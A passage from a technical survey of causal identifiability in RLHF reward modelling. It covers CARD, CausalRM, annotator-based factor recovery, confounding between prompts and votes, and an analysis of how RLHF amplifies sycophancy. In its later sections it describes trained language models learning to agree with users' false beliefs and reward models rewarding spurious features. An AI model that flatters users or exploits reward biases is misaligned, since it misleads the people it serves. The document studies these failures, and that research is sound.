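- $Z_C$, the "bias-free" factors, which are the largest set independent of the proxy.

Unlike in nonlinear ICA, the factors can influence each other. More accurate writers might hedge more, for example.

Their Theorem 1 makes one further assumption, which they call sufficient variability. Take any event $A$ with nonzero probability that involves the spurious factors, meaning that we can't describe it in terms of $Z_C$ alone. Then there must be two values of the proxy, $s_1$ and $s_2$, for which

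$$P(Z \in A \mid S = s_1) \ne P(Z \in A \mid S = s_2).$$

If a developer fits a model of the same form that exactly reproduces the joint distribution of texts and proxy, the theorem implies that the model's bias-free block is an invertible transformation of the true one.

The proof is by contradiction. The model's bias-free block is independent of the proxy, so any event defined by the block, such as "the first learned factor is above 1", is equally likely for short and long answers. Each of these events is also an event about the true factors. If the block depended on verbosity, at least one of these events would involve verbosity, and by assumption its probability would change with the proxy, contradicting this independence. The block therefore depends only on $Z_C$. It also contains all the information in $Z_C$, because the texts determine all the factors.

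If the true bias-free factors are accuracy and clarity, the method might return their sum and difference, or the cube of each. This is harmless because a reward model can learn to use the factors in any such form. Ng and colleagues also prove a result that relies on differences between annotators instead of a proxy.

The theorem takes the number of factors in each block as given. In *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) study a similar problem with images when this number is unknown. "Content" is what several collections of images have in common, and "style" is what differs. If the style block is too large, it can absorb all the content and leave the content block constant without violating any constraint. In a reward model, quality would then end up in the block that the developer discards. Shrestha and Fu prove that, under their other assumptions, keeping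 the style block as small as possible prevents this.

### How demanding the assumption is

If the spurious factors vary continuously, no proxy with only two values can satisfy the assumption of Ng and colleagues, although they write that two values are enough. Suppose the proxy labels answers as short or long, and verbosity is normal with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0 for short answers and 2 for long ones. The event "verbosity is between 0 and 2" then has a probability of 48% in both groups, even though it involves verbosity. Some event of this kind exists for any finite number of proxy values. The assumption therefore also fails in the work on images by Shrestha and Fu and in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), where a finite number of image collections takes the place of the proxy.

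A theorem's conclusion can be true even if its assumption fails, but in this example it can be false. Let quality $q$ be independent of verbosity and of the proxy, and consider

$$q' = q + (v-1)^2.$$

Verbosity is on average 1 below the midpoint for short answers and 1 above it for long ones, so its squared distance from the midpoint has the same distribution in both groups. This makes $q'$ independent of the proxy. Together, $q'$ and $v$ determine the text as well as $q$ and $v$ do. A method could therefore return $q'$ as the bias-free factor, even though $q'$ scores an answer with a verbosity of 4 nine points higher than an equally good answer with a verbosity of 1.

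An exact word count has many more values. Suppose that answers of length $s$ have a verbosity with mean $s$ and variance 1 on some continuous scale, and that quality is independent of both length and verbosity. The assumption still fails: if quality is positive half of the time, for example, the event "quality and verbosity are both positive or both negative" has a probability of 50% at every length. But the developer can now recover a single quality factor. A learned factor that is independent of length must have the same distribution at every level of verbosity. According to a lemma in *Causal Component Analysis* (2023), a single smooth factor with this property can't depend on verbosity.

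The lemma doesn't extend to two quality factors. Let accuracy and clarity be independent standard normals, and rotate them by an angle that grows with verbosity, from 0° at $v=0$ to 90° at $v=1$. The rotated pair has the same distribution at every verbosity, so it is independent of the proxy. But its first coordinate is accuracy when $v=0$ and clarity when $v=1$. A reward model that takes only the pair as input has no information about verbosity, so it can't determine which quality the first coordinate measures. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) needs a separate assumption to rule out solutions of this kind.

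Training tends to favour simpler functions, so a neural network may never learn such a strange rotation. But that would be due to the network's training, and more texts would still not make the factors identifiable.

### What independence from length removes

Even if the method recovers the bias-free factors perfectly, they may not contain everything that makes an answer good. Ng and colleagues define a factor as spurious if it depends on the proxy. If better answers really are longer, quality depends on length, so it falls in the spurious block, which is not part of the reward model's input.

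A method that looks for one factor independent of length may still find part of the quality. Let $L$ be standardized length and suppose

$$q = 0.6L + 0.8e,$$

where $e$ is standard normal and independent of length. The method can keep $e$, which accounts for 64% of the variance in quality. Now compare an answer with $L=2$ and $e=0$ to one with $L=0$ and $e=0.5$. Their qualities are 1.2 and 0.4, but a reward based on $e$ prefers the second.

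In the earlier example, Ana and Ben's votes couldn't show how much a long answer's length was worth. Requiring quality to be independent of length settles this by assumption, as an anchor would, because it attributes any average difference in quality between long and short answers to bias.

The text includes the prompt, so the method can also remove information about what the user asked. Requests for tutorials get longer answers than requests for dates, which makes the type of request a spurious factor under the definition. Without information about the type of request, a reward model may be unable to predict whether a one-line answer is appropriate. A developer could reduce this problem by measuring length relative to other answers to the same prompt.

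Timilsina and colleagues object to another independence assumption, that style is independent of content. In images, for example, the lighting depends on the objects in the scene. They assume instead that small changes in content and small changes in style move the image in perpendicular directions, but they still require content to have the same distribution in every collection. For answers, this would mean that quality has the same distribution at every length, so their approach doesn't help if longer answers are better.

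The method also leaves some biases in place. If annotators are impressed by a confident tone, and confidence is unrelated to length, then confidence counts as a "bias-free" factor and the reward model can still reward it. Ng and colleagues make clear that "bias-free" means free of bias relative to the chosen proxy.

Identifying the right factors doesn't guarantee the right reward for them either. Suppose accuracy is independent of length, but accurate answers hedge more, and hedging also increases with length. Hedging is then a spurious factor. If each unit of accuracy comes with one extra unit of hedging on average, and annotators add 1 for each unit of accuracy but subtract 1.5 for each unit of hedging, then each unit of accuracy lowers the perceived reward by 0.5 on average. A reward model that uses only accuracy will learn from these votes to give more accurate answers lower rewards.

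### Tests of the method

Ng and colleagues call their method CARD. Its first stage trains a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each text into a few numbers and a decoder tries to reconstruct the text from them. The encoder uses BERT and the decoder GPT-2, two older language models. The numbers are divided into spurious ones, whose distribution may change with the proxy, and bias-free ones, which a penalty discourages from depending on the proxy. In theory the penalty is unnecessary with unlimited data, but it helped in practice. The second stage trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on the bias-free numbers alone.

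The first stage uses no preference labels, so biased votes can't influence which factors count as bias-free. But when the texts fit several sets of factors, votes also can't help choose among them. In the rotation example, the true accuracy and clarity would usually predict votes better than the rotated pair, but CARD fixes its factors before using any votes.

The first experiment used artificial data with known factors and a two-valued proxy, with 20,000 samples for each value. Ng and colleagues tested how well the learned bias-free factors predicted the true ones, to check whether any quality was lost, and how well the true factors predicted the learned ones, to check whether the learned factors contained anything else. The average $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.83. The theorem doesn't apply to a two-valued proxy, so this result doesn't confirm it, but it is evidence that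 the method can still recover much of the right information.

In the second experiment, on sycophancy, each user asked a question and tentatively suggested an answer, which was right in some prompts and wrong in others. The preferred response was always the correct one. In the training data, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses when the user was right, and to 20% of the rejected responses when the user was wrong. They then varied these percentages in the test data, so that the phrase became a less reliable or even misleading sign of a correct response.

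The third experiment used shoe reviews, and the preferred response was the one that correctly labelled a review as positive or negative. In training, positive reviews tended to mention colour and negative reviews tended to mention size. This association varied in the test data and was sometimes reversed.

CARD was compared with a plain reward model on BERT's representation of the text and with CRM, a 2025 method that penalizes a reward for varying with the spurious feature. The accuracies below are for the test condition in which each method did worst:

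| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| Plain | 47% | 31% |
| Random rewards | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the only method that clearly beat random rewards in both experiments, though not by a wide margin. In the sycophancy test, its accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained without the planted phrases, while the plain model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 15 points.

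Separating the factors may explain only a small part of the gain on the shoe reviews. When Ng and colleagues trained a reward model on all of CARD's learned factors, including the spurious ones, replacing BERT's representation with the autoencoder's raised the worst accuracy by 24 points, to 55%. Removing the spurious factors added another 5 points. It more clearly reduced how strongly predictions depended on the planted concepts, with a measure of that dependence falling from 0.42 to 0.15.

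The sycophancy data also violate the assumption that quality is independent of the proxy. If users were right in half of the prompts, 80% of the training responses with the phrase were correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness was therefore a spurious factor by definition. CARD still succeeded, so it can tolerate some dependence, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Neither text experiment included biased annotators. The phrase and the concepts were more common in certain responses or reviews, but never caused anyone to choose the wrong response. The experiments therefore test whether a reward model can avoid a misleading shortcut when every label is right. If annotators choose a worse answer because it is longer, the label is wrong. The hedging example shows how such errors can distort the reward even when the model uses only the right factors.

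### A factored method without a proxy

Developers often don't know which spurious features to measure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that needs no proxy. CausalRM takes a language model's embedding of a prompt and answer, which is a long list of numbers, and encodes it into a "causal" block of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" block of 512.

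In CausalRM, the reward depends only on the causal block. A second predictor is trained to predict the votes from the non-causal block, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. Another part of the network reconstructs the embedding from both blocks, so that information isn't lost. Penalties limit how much information each block can hold. Unlike CARD, CausalRM therefore uses the votes to decide which information goes into each block.

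This creates a problem if the annotators are biased. When they favour long answers, length helps predict their votes. Training then pushes length out of the non-causal block, and the causal block can use it to predict votes better. The training objective therefore favours putting the bias in the block that the reward model uses.

Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable up to an invertible transformation, assuming that the spurious factors have no effect on the labels once the causal factors are known. If annotators choose an answer because it is long, length counts as a causal factor. The theorem then applies to the factors behind the perceived reward, and the intended reward may depend on only some of them.

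The proof also requires data from several environments that change the spurious factors but not the distribution of the causal block. CausalRM's training objective doesn't use environments or enforce this invariance. The theorem makes the same variability assumption as Ng and colleagues, with environments in place of proxy values, so a finite number of environments can't satisfy it when the spurious factors are continuous.

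A rule for predicting a target can be identified without identifying the hidden factors, but the target has to be observed. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, consider the rule whose worst error is smallest when someone sets the hidden factors to arbitrary values. They prove that this rule is unique for all observations the factors can produce, even though the factors remain unidentified. This doesn't avoid the problems above, because a developer observes votes, not the intended reward. A rule that predicts votes well whatever the length of the answers has to include the annotators' taste for length, since that taste affects their votes.

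CausalRM did well in experiments where the spurious feature didn't influence the labels. In the mathematics data, the preferred solution was the one with the correct answer, so length couldn't make a wrong solution win. Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions by length and found that CausalRM's average reward had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the groups. It was 0.09 with CRM's type of penalty and 0.12 with ODIN, a method designed specifically for length bias. When they changed only the final answer from right to wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for a standard reward model. A language model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the test problems from the same sources as the training data, compared with 67.8% for one trained with a standard reward model.

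In a test on dialogue, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. So when only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Adding the phrase reduced the standard reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2%, but CausalRM's only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

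The penalties on information seem to matter more for this result than the attempt to hide the votes from the non-causal block. Accuracy was 67.3% without that attempt but 46.0%, worse than guessing, without the penalties. As in the CARD experiments, Yang and colleagues added the phrase after the labels already existed, so the test doesn't cover cases where a phrase changes people's choices.

### Does text have invertible factors?

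The identifiability theorems for both methods assume that an invertible function connects the hidden factors to the text or its embedding. Taken literally, this is impossible for text if the factors vary continuously. A continuous factor can take infinitely many values, but a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many answers of up to 1,000 words. Many slightly different levels of quality must therefore lead to the same answer, so the answer doesn't determine which level produced it.

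This would matter little if the text still determined quality closely enough to rank answers. But the factors also have to account for everything else in the text, including every name, example and choice of wording. Shrestha and Fu point out that high-dimensional data can still be described invertibly with fewer numbers if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. This assumption is natural for photographs, where lighting or an object's position can change gradually, but less so for text, where words change in discrete steps.

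Accuracy is especially hard to capture this way because a right answer and a wrong one can be almost identical as texts. For example, an answer that dates *The Hobbit* to 21 September 1937 is right, but changing the date to 22 September makes it wrong. If an encoder is trained mainly to reconstruct text, confusing these dates adds little to its training error, while confusing the topic or style adds much more. CARD's first stage ignores the votes, so nothing else in its training encourages the encoder to preserve the difference. If the encoder drops it, the second stage can't recover it, however many votes it uses.

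## Many annotators whose biases differ

A developer may not know which biases to measure and so have no proxy. If the developer knows who made each judgment, differences between the annotators can help instead. Suppose all annotators value the same few qualities, such as accuracy, and each also has biases that some of the others lack. The intended preference is then the ordering of answers by the qualities that everyone values. Ng and colleagues, whose method CARD relies on a proxy, also prove that these shared qualities can be identified without one. Their proof requires numerical ratings from a large and varied pool of annotators, and it doesn't determine how much each quality matters.

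### What all annotators respond to

An unknown function $h$ turns a text $T$ into $n$ hidden factors. Annotator $k$ rates the text by a weighted sum of these factors, plus random error:

$$R_k = w_k \cdot h(T) + \varepsilon_k.$$

Let $A_k$ be the set of factors to which annotator $k$ gives a nonzero weight. Theorem 2 of Ng and colleagues gives conditions under which the ratings identify the factors in the intersection $A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_K$ as a block, up to an invertible transformation. Their Corollary 1 also assumes that every annotator uses every intended factor and that no bias is common to all annotators, so the intersection contains exactly the intended factors.

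Suppose Dina, Emil and Farah have these weights:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Length | Agreement with the user | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Emil | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Farah | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Only accuracy and clarity have nonzero weights in every row. If the theorem applied, the developer would get two numbers for each answer, and together they would determine its accuracy and clarity. Neither number would depend on length, agreement or formatting.

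Suppose all three also favour a confident tone. The intersection then includes confidence, and the developer gets three numbers that mix accuracy, clarity and confidence. The ratings don't show which of these qualities is the bias. If everyone gives confidence a weight of 0.5, a wrong answer with a confidence of 3 gains 1.5 from its tone, more than Dina would add for one unit of accuracy. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by everyone looks the same as an intended factor, and Ferrara and colleagues prove this for a bias towards a visible attribute.

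A factor is in the intersection if every annotator responds to it, however strongly and in whichever direction. If half of the annotators like bullet points and the other half dislike them, formatting is in everyone's set and counts as intended. A group of annotators who are completely indifferent to tone would remove tone from the intersection, and the developer wouldn't need to know in advance who they were.

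### Why three people are not enough

Ratings from three annotators aren't enough to separate five factors. Let $s$ be any number that a program could compute from a text, such as how often the letter "e" occurs. We can write Dina's reward as the sum of two factors, $s$ and her reward minus $s$, and split Emil's and Farah's rewards the same way. Then $s$ is the only factor all three share, and this explanation fits their ratings perfectly with fewer factors per person than the true explanation.

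The theorem therefore requires at least as many annotators with linearly independent weights as there are factors. We can meet this condition by treating Dina, Emil and Farah as three types, each with many members whose exact weights differ. All rewards of Dina's type are weighted sums of accuracy, clarity and length, so a fourth member's reward is normally a weighted sum of any three others' rewards. Four annotators of mixed types would show this pattern only by coincidence, so the developer can use it to sort people into types. A reward can be written both as a weighted sum of rewards from Dina's type and as a weighted sum of rewards from Emil's type exactly when it is a weighted sum of accuracy and clarity. In this example, four annotators of each type would be enough if the developer knew their rewards exactly.

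Without sorting annotators, the general proof first shows that the factors in any two perfect explanations are related by an invertible matrix. It then assumes sparsity, meaning that each person responds to only a few factors. Suppose a model replaces accuracy with "accuracy plus length". Emil doesn't care about length, so the model has to subtract it to match his ratings, and he now uses four factors instead of three. The proof rules out such explanations by allowing each annotator no more factors than they truly use, a number a developer wouldn't know. It also caps the number of shared factors at the true number, which a developer wouldn't know either, though the first limit already guarantees this cap.

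This argument fails if people who use the same factors all weight them in the same ratio. If everyone of Dina's type valued length exactly as much as accuracy, treating "accuracy plus length" as a single factor would mean one fewer factor for each of them. That could lower the total number of factors, which the search minimizes, even though each person of Emil's type would need one more. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that weights vary freely among people who use the same factors.

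A mixture in the other direction is harder to rule out. Suppose the model replaces length with "length plus twice accuracy". Only annotators of Dina's type use this factor, and they already use accuracy, so nobody needs an extra factor. But Dina's weight on accuracy falls from 1 to $1 - 2 \times 0.8 = -0.6$. If the model redefines agreement and formatting in the same way, Emil's and Farah's weights become −0.5 and −0.6. All three seem to dislike accuracy, yet the model fits every rating as well as before. The theorem identifies accuracy and clarity as the shared factors, but doesn't show that people want more of them.

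Ng and colleagues would next train a reward model on the shared factors alone. If the biases vary independently of accuracy and clarity, more accurate answers get higher ratings on average and the sign is correct. Otherwise the sign can be wrong, as in the earlier example of accurate answers that hedge more.

### Linear rewards

In a linear model, a factor can be any function of the text, such as the logarithm of its word count, but the function has to be the same for everyone. If some people tire of an answer after 300 words and others after 600, a single length factor can't describe both groups. The model also needs an extra factor if someone likes formatting only in long answers.

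In return, the theorem doesn't require $h$ to be invertible, so the objection that text has no invertible continuous factors doesn't apply. But the factors must vary separately, because ratings can't distinguish two factors that always change in the same proportion.

### Tasks and views

The proof adapts a result about multi-task learning, in which one model learns several prediction tasks from the same inputs. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that if each task depends on only a few hidden factors, the sparsest predictors can recover every factor individually, up to order and scale. Ng and colleagues treat each annotator as a task.

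The original theorem requires that, for every factor, the tasks that don't use it between them use all the others. When the tasks are annotators who all value accuracy, none leaves it out, so the requirement fails. Ng and colleagues drop this requirement, so they recover the shared factors only as a block.

Lachapelle and colleagues assume infinitely many tasks and show that three may not be enough to identify the underlying factors. In their example, each task adds two of three factors with equal weights. Three different factors, each a mixture of all the originals, explain the tasks perfectly, and each task still uses only two of them. A finite pool of annotators can have the same problem unless their weights are varied enough.

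In an experiment with images of coloured shapes, their method recovered six known factors well, even when the factors were strongly correlated, as long as the penalty on using more factors had the right strength. But they note that the right strength can't be identified from accuracy on new data, because factors that mix the true ones can predict equally well. A developer would have the same difficulty with annotators.

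Related work compares two versions of the same image. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that an encoder recovers the content shared by the two versions as a block if it gives both the same output while preserving as much information as possible. In a simulation where style partly depended on content, the encoder's output explained 99% of the variance in content but also 80% of the variance in style. Likewise, if accurate answers tend to be longer, a perfectly recovered accuracy factor will still predict length.

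*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends this to any number of views that each depend on some of the factors. An X-ray and a blood test, for example, show different aspects of a patient's health. Yao, Xu and colleagues define the shared content as the intersection of the views' factors, as Ng and colleagues do for annotators. But each view has to determine all of its own factors, and one rating can't determine accuracy, clarity and length, although the ratings of three people of Dina's type could together. This is why the theorem for annotators needs linear rewards and many people, whereas two images can be enough.

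### From ratings to votes

Theorem 2 assumes that each annotator gives each text a numerical rating, but a vote provides only one noisy bit about the difference between two answers. The proof can be adapted to votes if each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(w_k \cdot [h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)]\big).$$

Lachapelle and colleagues allow labels to be categories, so we can treat a pair of answers as the input, the vote as its label, and the differences between the two answers' factors as the input's factors. Each win probability then determines a weighted sum of these differences, just as an average rating determines a weighted sum of the factors. An annotator's consistency in voting multiplies all of that person's weights by the same number, so weights of zero stay zero. But if the noise varies from answer to answer, win rates no longer determine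 the reward differences, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows.

The factors must also vary among answers to the same prompt, since anything those answers have in common cancels when they are compared. For $n$ factors, the developer needs at least $n$ pairs of answers with linearly independent differences. Even then, votes recover the shared factors only up to a constant for each prompt.

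The biggest practical difficulty is how many votes each annotator must cast. The theorem treats each annotator's win probabilities as known, and the intersection depends on which weights are exactly zero. If an annotator gives length a weight of 0.1, an answer that is one unit longer but otherwise equal wins 52.5% of that person's votes, compared with 50% if the weight were zero. Detecting this difference reliably takes about 3,000 votes from that person.

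Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted linear rewards for individual users to real comparisons. Each user's reward combines a few directions in a language model's representation of the text, and each weight is the sum of a part shared by all users and a personal deviation. They show that the comparisons identify the span of these directions, but not the individual directions. This matches the first step of Ng and colleagues' proof, but Eldagla and colleagues' model has no sparsity assumption that would help identify the individual directions.

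The test on Community Alignment, a dataset with judgments from five countries, used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part predicted 67% of new votes correctly, compared with 64% for an existing reward model. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, and they gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

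The method did find differences that Eldagla and colleagues planted. For simulated users with conflicting tastes, each user's own direction predicted 91% of votes, compared with only 52% for a single direction shared by everyone. When they added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have detected strong differences of this form in the real data, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that the representation encodes differently.

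The theorem requires several distinct directions, so a dataset that reveals only a common direction is of little use for applying it. The common direction doesn't isolate the intended factors either. The average of Dina's, Emil's and Farah's weights still includes 0.27 for length, 0.2 for agreement and 0.3 for formatting. Ng and colleagues' experiments all use a proxy, so none of them tests Theorem 2 with ratings or votes.

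### Annotators who miss something

Each additional annotator can only shrink the intersection, which helps remove biases. MultiPref has 227 annotators, and if each independently had a 95% chance of favouring a confident tone, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 100,000. But if each independently had just a 1% chance of ignoring clarity, there would be a 90% chance that at least one did. The intersection would then exclude clarity, and the reward model couldn't use it to choose between two equally accurate answers. A single annotator who voted at random would leave the intersection empty, because random votes ignore every factor.

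A developer could instead keep every factor that at least 90% of annotators use. The proof extends to this rule. If more people use accuracy than length, someone must use accuracy but not length, and mixing length into accuracy would force that person to use an extra factor. Under this rule, a few careless annotators do no harm, but a bias that at least 90% of annotators share counts as intended.

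Neither rule protects a minority of annotators who are the only ones to notice a real fault. Suppose the developer's instructions ask for secure code, but only 5% of annotators can notice that a program exposes users' passwords. The others judge whether it runs and is easy to read. Security is missing from most people's sets, so both rules discard it as a bias. They would also discard information about the Pell Grant if only low-income students cared about it, even when mentioning the grant raises average utility.

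Removing the other 95% of annotators would preserve the preference for secure code, but also any bias that the experts share. The developer can't tell from the ratings whether to do this, because the same 5% could produce exactly the same pattern if they disliked a harmless programming style instead. The developer therefore has to find out what they were reacting to.

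## Judges who write the prompts, and qualities that always occur together

To find out what annotators react to, a developer can look for comparisons in which only one quality changes. Ordinary feedback contains few of these, because users often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, and because some qualities nearly always occur together. If the intended preference is the developer's ordering of answers by quality, even unlimited votes from unbiased people might not determine it, because different people may judge different kinds of answer, or two qualities may never occur apart.

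### A common cause of the prompt and the vote

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat a comparison like a medical trial, where the prompt and the two answers are the treatment and the vote is the outcome. Each person would cast some vote on any pair, but we only observe their votes on the pairs they saw. Those votes reliably predict the rest only if what people see is unrelated to how they would vote. A factor that influences both is called a confounder.

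One of their examples is medical expertise. Experts ask more specialized questions than laypeople, and they also like technical answers more. Suppose half of all users are experts. On any question, experts choose a technical answer over a plain one 80% of the time, and laypeople do so 30% of the time. If experts cast 90% of the votes on specialized questions, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of them. If experts cast 10% of the votes on everyday questions, it wins only 35%. A reward model trained without data on who voted will learn to score technical answers higher on specialized questions, although the type of question didn't affect anyone's choice. If the developer assigned questions to users at random, the technical answer would win 55% of the votes on both kinds of question.

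### When accuracy and length never separate

Now suppose that the developer does assign pairs at random, but every accurate answer in the data is long and every inaccurate one is short. Let accuracy add $a$ to an answer's perceived reward and length add $b$. If accurate, long answers beat inaccurate, short ones 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, so $a+b=2$. The votes say nothing else about $a$ and $b$:

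| Accuracy $a$ | Length $b$ | How often a short, accurate answer would beat a long, inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 12% |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. The difference matters once training begins, because the language model may learn to write long, inaccurate answers.

If the data included some long, inaccurate answers, comparing them with short, inaccurate ones would give $b$, and subtraction would then give $a$. But this assumes that length adds as much reward to an accurate answer as to an inaccurate one. Without that assumption, the reward of a short, accurate answer stays unknown until someone judges one.

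Causal inference calls the missing condition overlap, or positivity: every treatment must have some chance of occurring. Taken literally, this would require votes on every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead assume that texts affect votes only through a limited set of features. Their condition, latent positivity, requires every combination of those features to occur:

$$P(z^X, z, z') > 0,$$

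where $z^X$ describes the prompt and $z$ and $z'$ describe the two answers. If there is also no confounding, votes on existing pairs determine how people would vote on a new pair with the same features. This takes the features as known, although finding them is itself a hard problem, as the theorems behind CARD show.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when overlap is poor but not absent. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers are scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined an answer's reward as one quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score, and used this reward to label each pair. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying how strongly the differences in the two scores were correlated. The reward models were trained only on the texts and labels, not the scores.

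| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Accuracy on pairs where the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs, in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, are harder even without correlation. The effect of poor overlap is therefore the drop from 64.5% to 57.8%, which a developer would miss by testing only on the same kind of pairs. If the score differences were normally distributed, half of the pairs would conflict at a correlation of 0, but only 14% at 0.9. In the full dataset, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63. Every combination still occurred, so the drop reflects a shortage of informative data rather than a failure of identification.

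### Users whose goals shape their prompts

Their other experiment combines confounding with poor overlap. In Anthropic's data, people testing helpfulness asked for assistance, and the labels favour the more helpful answer. People testing harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the labels favour the less harmful answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar added Siththaranjan and colleagues' labels, which apply the other criterion to each type of prompt. They then treated the criterion behind each label as the judge's goal and varied how often it matched the type of prompt.

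They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons each. All three knew the judge's goal but not the type of prompt. The basic model received the goal as an extra input. The "multihead" model used one representation of the text for both goals, with a separate output for each. The "adversarial" model also penalized its representation for revealing the goal, to discourage it from relying on the type of prompt. Accuracy on pairs where goal and prompt did not match was as follows:

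| Goal matched prompt in training | Basic | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched pairs. When 100% of the pairs were matched, no judge with the goal of helpfulness judged a harmful prompt, so the data couldn't show what such a judge would choose on one. The adversarial model then had the highest accuracy on matched pairs, 68.4%, and the lowest on mismatched pairs. The developer in this experiment knew every judge's goal, but developers often don't in practice.

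### When the prompt states the judge's opinion

A user's beliefs can also shape both the prompt and the vote. Someone who thinks muscle turns into fat without exercise may say so in the question, then prefer an answer that agrees. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how such preferences change a model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief expressed in the prompt. This agreement can make the worse answer win, which the phrase planted in CARD's sycophancy experiment could not do.

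For a prompt $x$ with a false belief, draw an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ from the model before preference training. Their statistic is the average log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing one:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1 \mid x)}\right].$$

If Bradley–Terry fits the votes, $B(x)$ equals the average learned reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If it doesn't fit, $B(x)$ and this difference can have opposite signs, unless $B(x)$ is large compared with the error of the fit.

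Training then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, as in DPO's exact solution. The odds that the model agrees with the user therefore change by the factor

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r(x,y_1)/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r(x,y_0)/\beta}]}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, training changes the model only slightly, and this factor is above 1 if $B(x)$ is positive and below 1 if it is negative. Under stronger training, the answers with the highest rewards affect the factor most, and it can be below 1 even if $B(x)$ is positive, or above 1 even if it is negative.

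For example, suppose every correction has a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers are persuasive and beat a correction 60% of the time. The rest are blatantly wrong and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of votes overall, yet $B(x)$ is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, so very light training makes the model agree slightly less. Stronger training raises the odds of agreeing, by 35% with $\beta = 1$ and about 52-fold with $\beta = 0.1$, because the model stops giving the blatant answers and gives more of the persuasive ones. A negative $B(x)$ therefore doesn't rule out sycophancy at the training strengths that developers use.

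The statistic can reveal a bias because the developer already knows that the user's belief is false. But answers that agree with the user may also be warmer or more confident, and judges may be responding to those qualities.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this tilt in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each prompt, they had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several answers from another model, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. They acknowledge that the agreeing and correcting answers may also have differed in style, because they came from different instructions.

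One proposal to stop training from increasing sycophancy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. If the factor above exceeds 1, the smallest sufficient penalty is $\beta$ times its logarithm. This penalty keeps the rate of agreement where it was before training, like the reference-model anchor in BA-DPO, but it requires a program that reliably detects agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. Suppose 20% of people believe the claim about muscle and choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 10% of the time. If the believers who write such prompts also judge the answers, the log-odds for agreement are 1.39. If judges are drawn at random, the agreeing answer gets 24% of votes, and the log-odds are −1.15. Separate judges would help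 less if most people shared the misconception, or if judges favoured agreement because it seems kinder to the user.

### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

If the developer can't assign prompts at random but has recorded the confounder, a standard formula can correct for it. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply it to preference data. For a confounder $u$,

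$$P_{\text{adjusted}}(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x, u)\,P(u).$$

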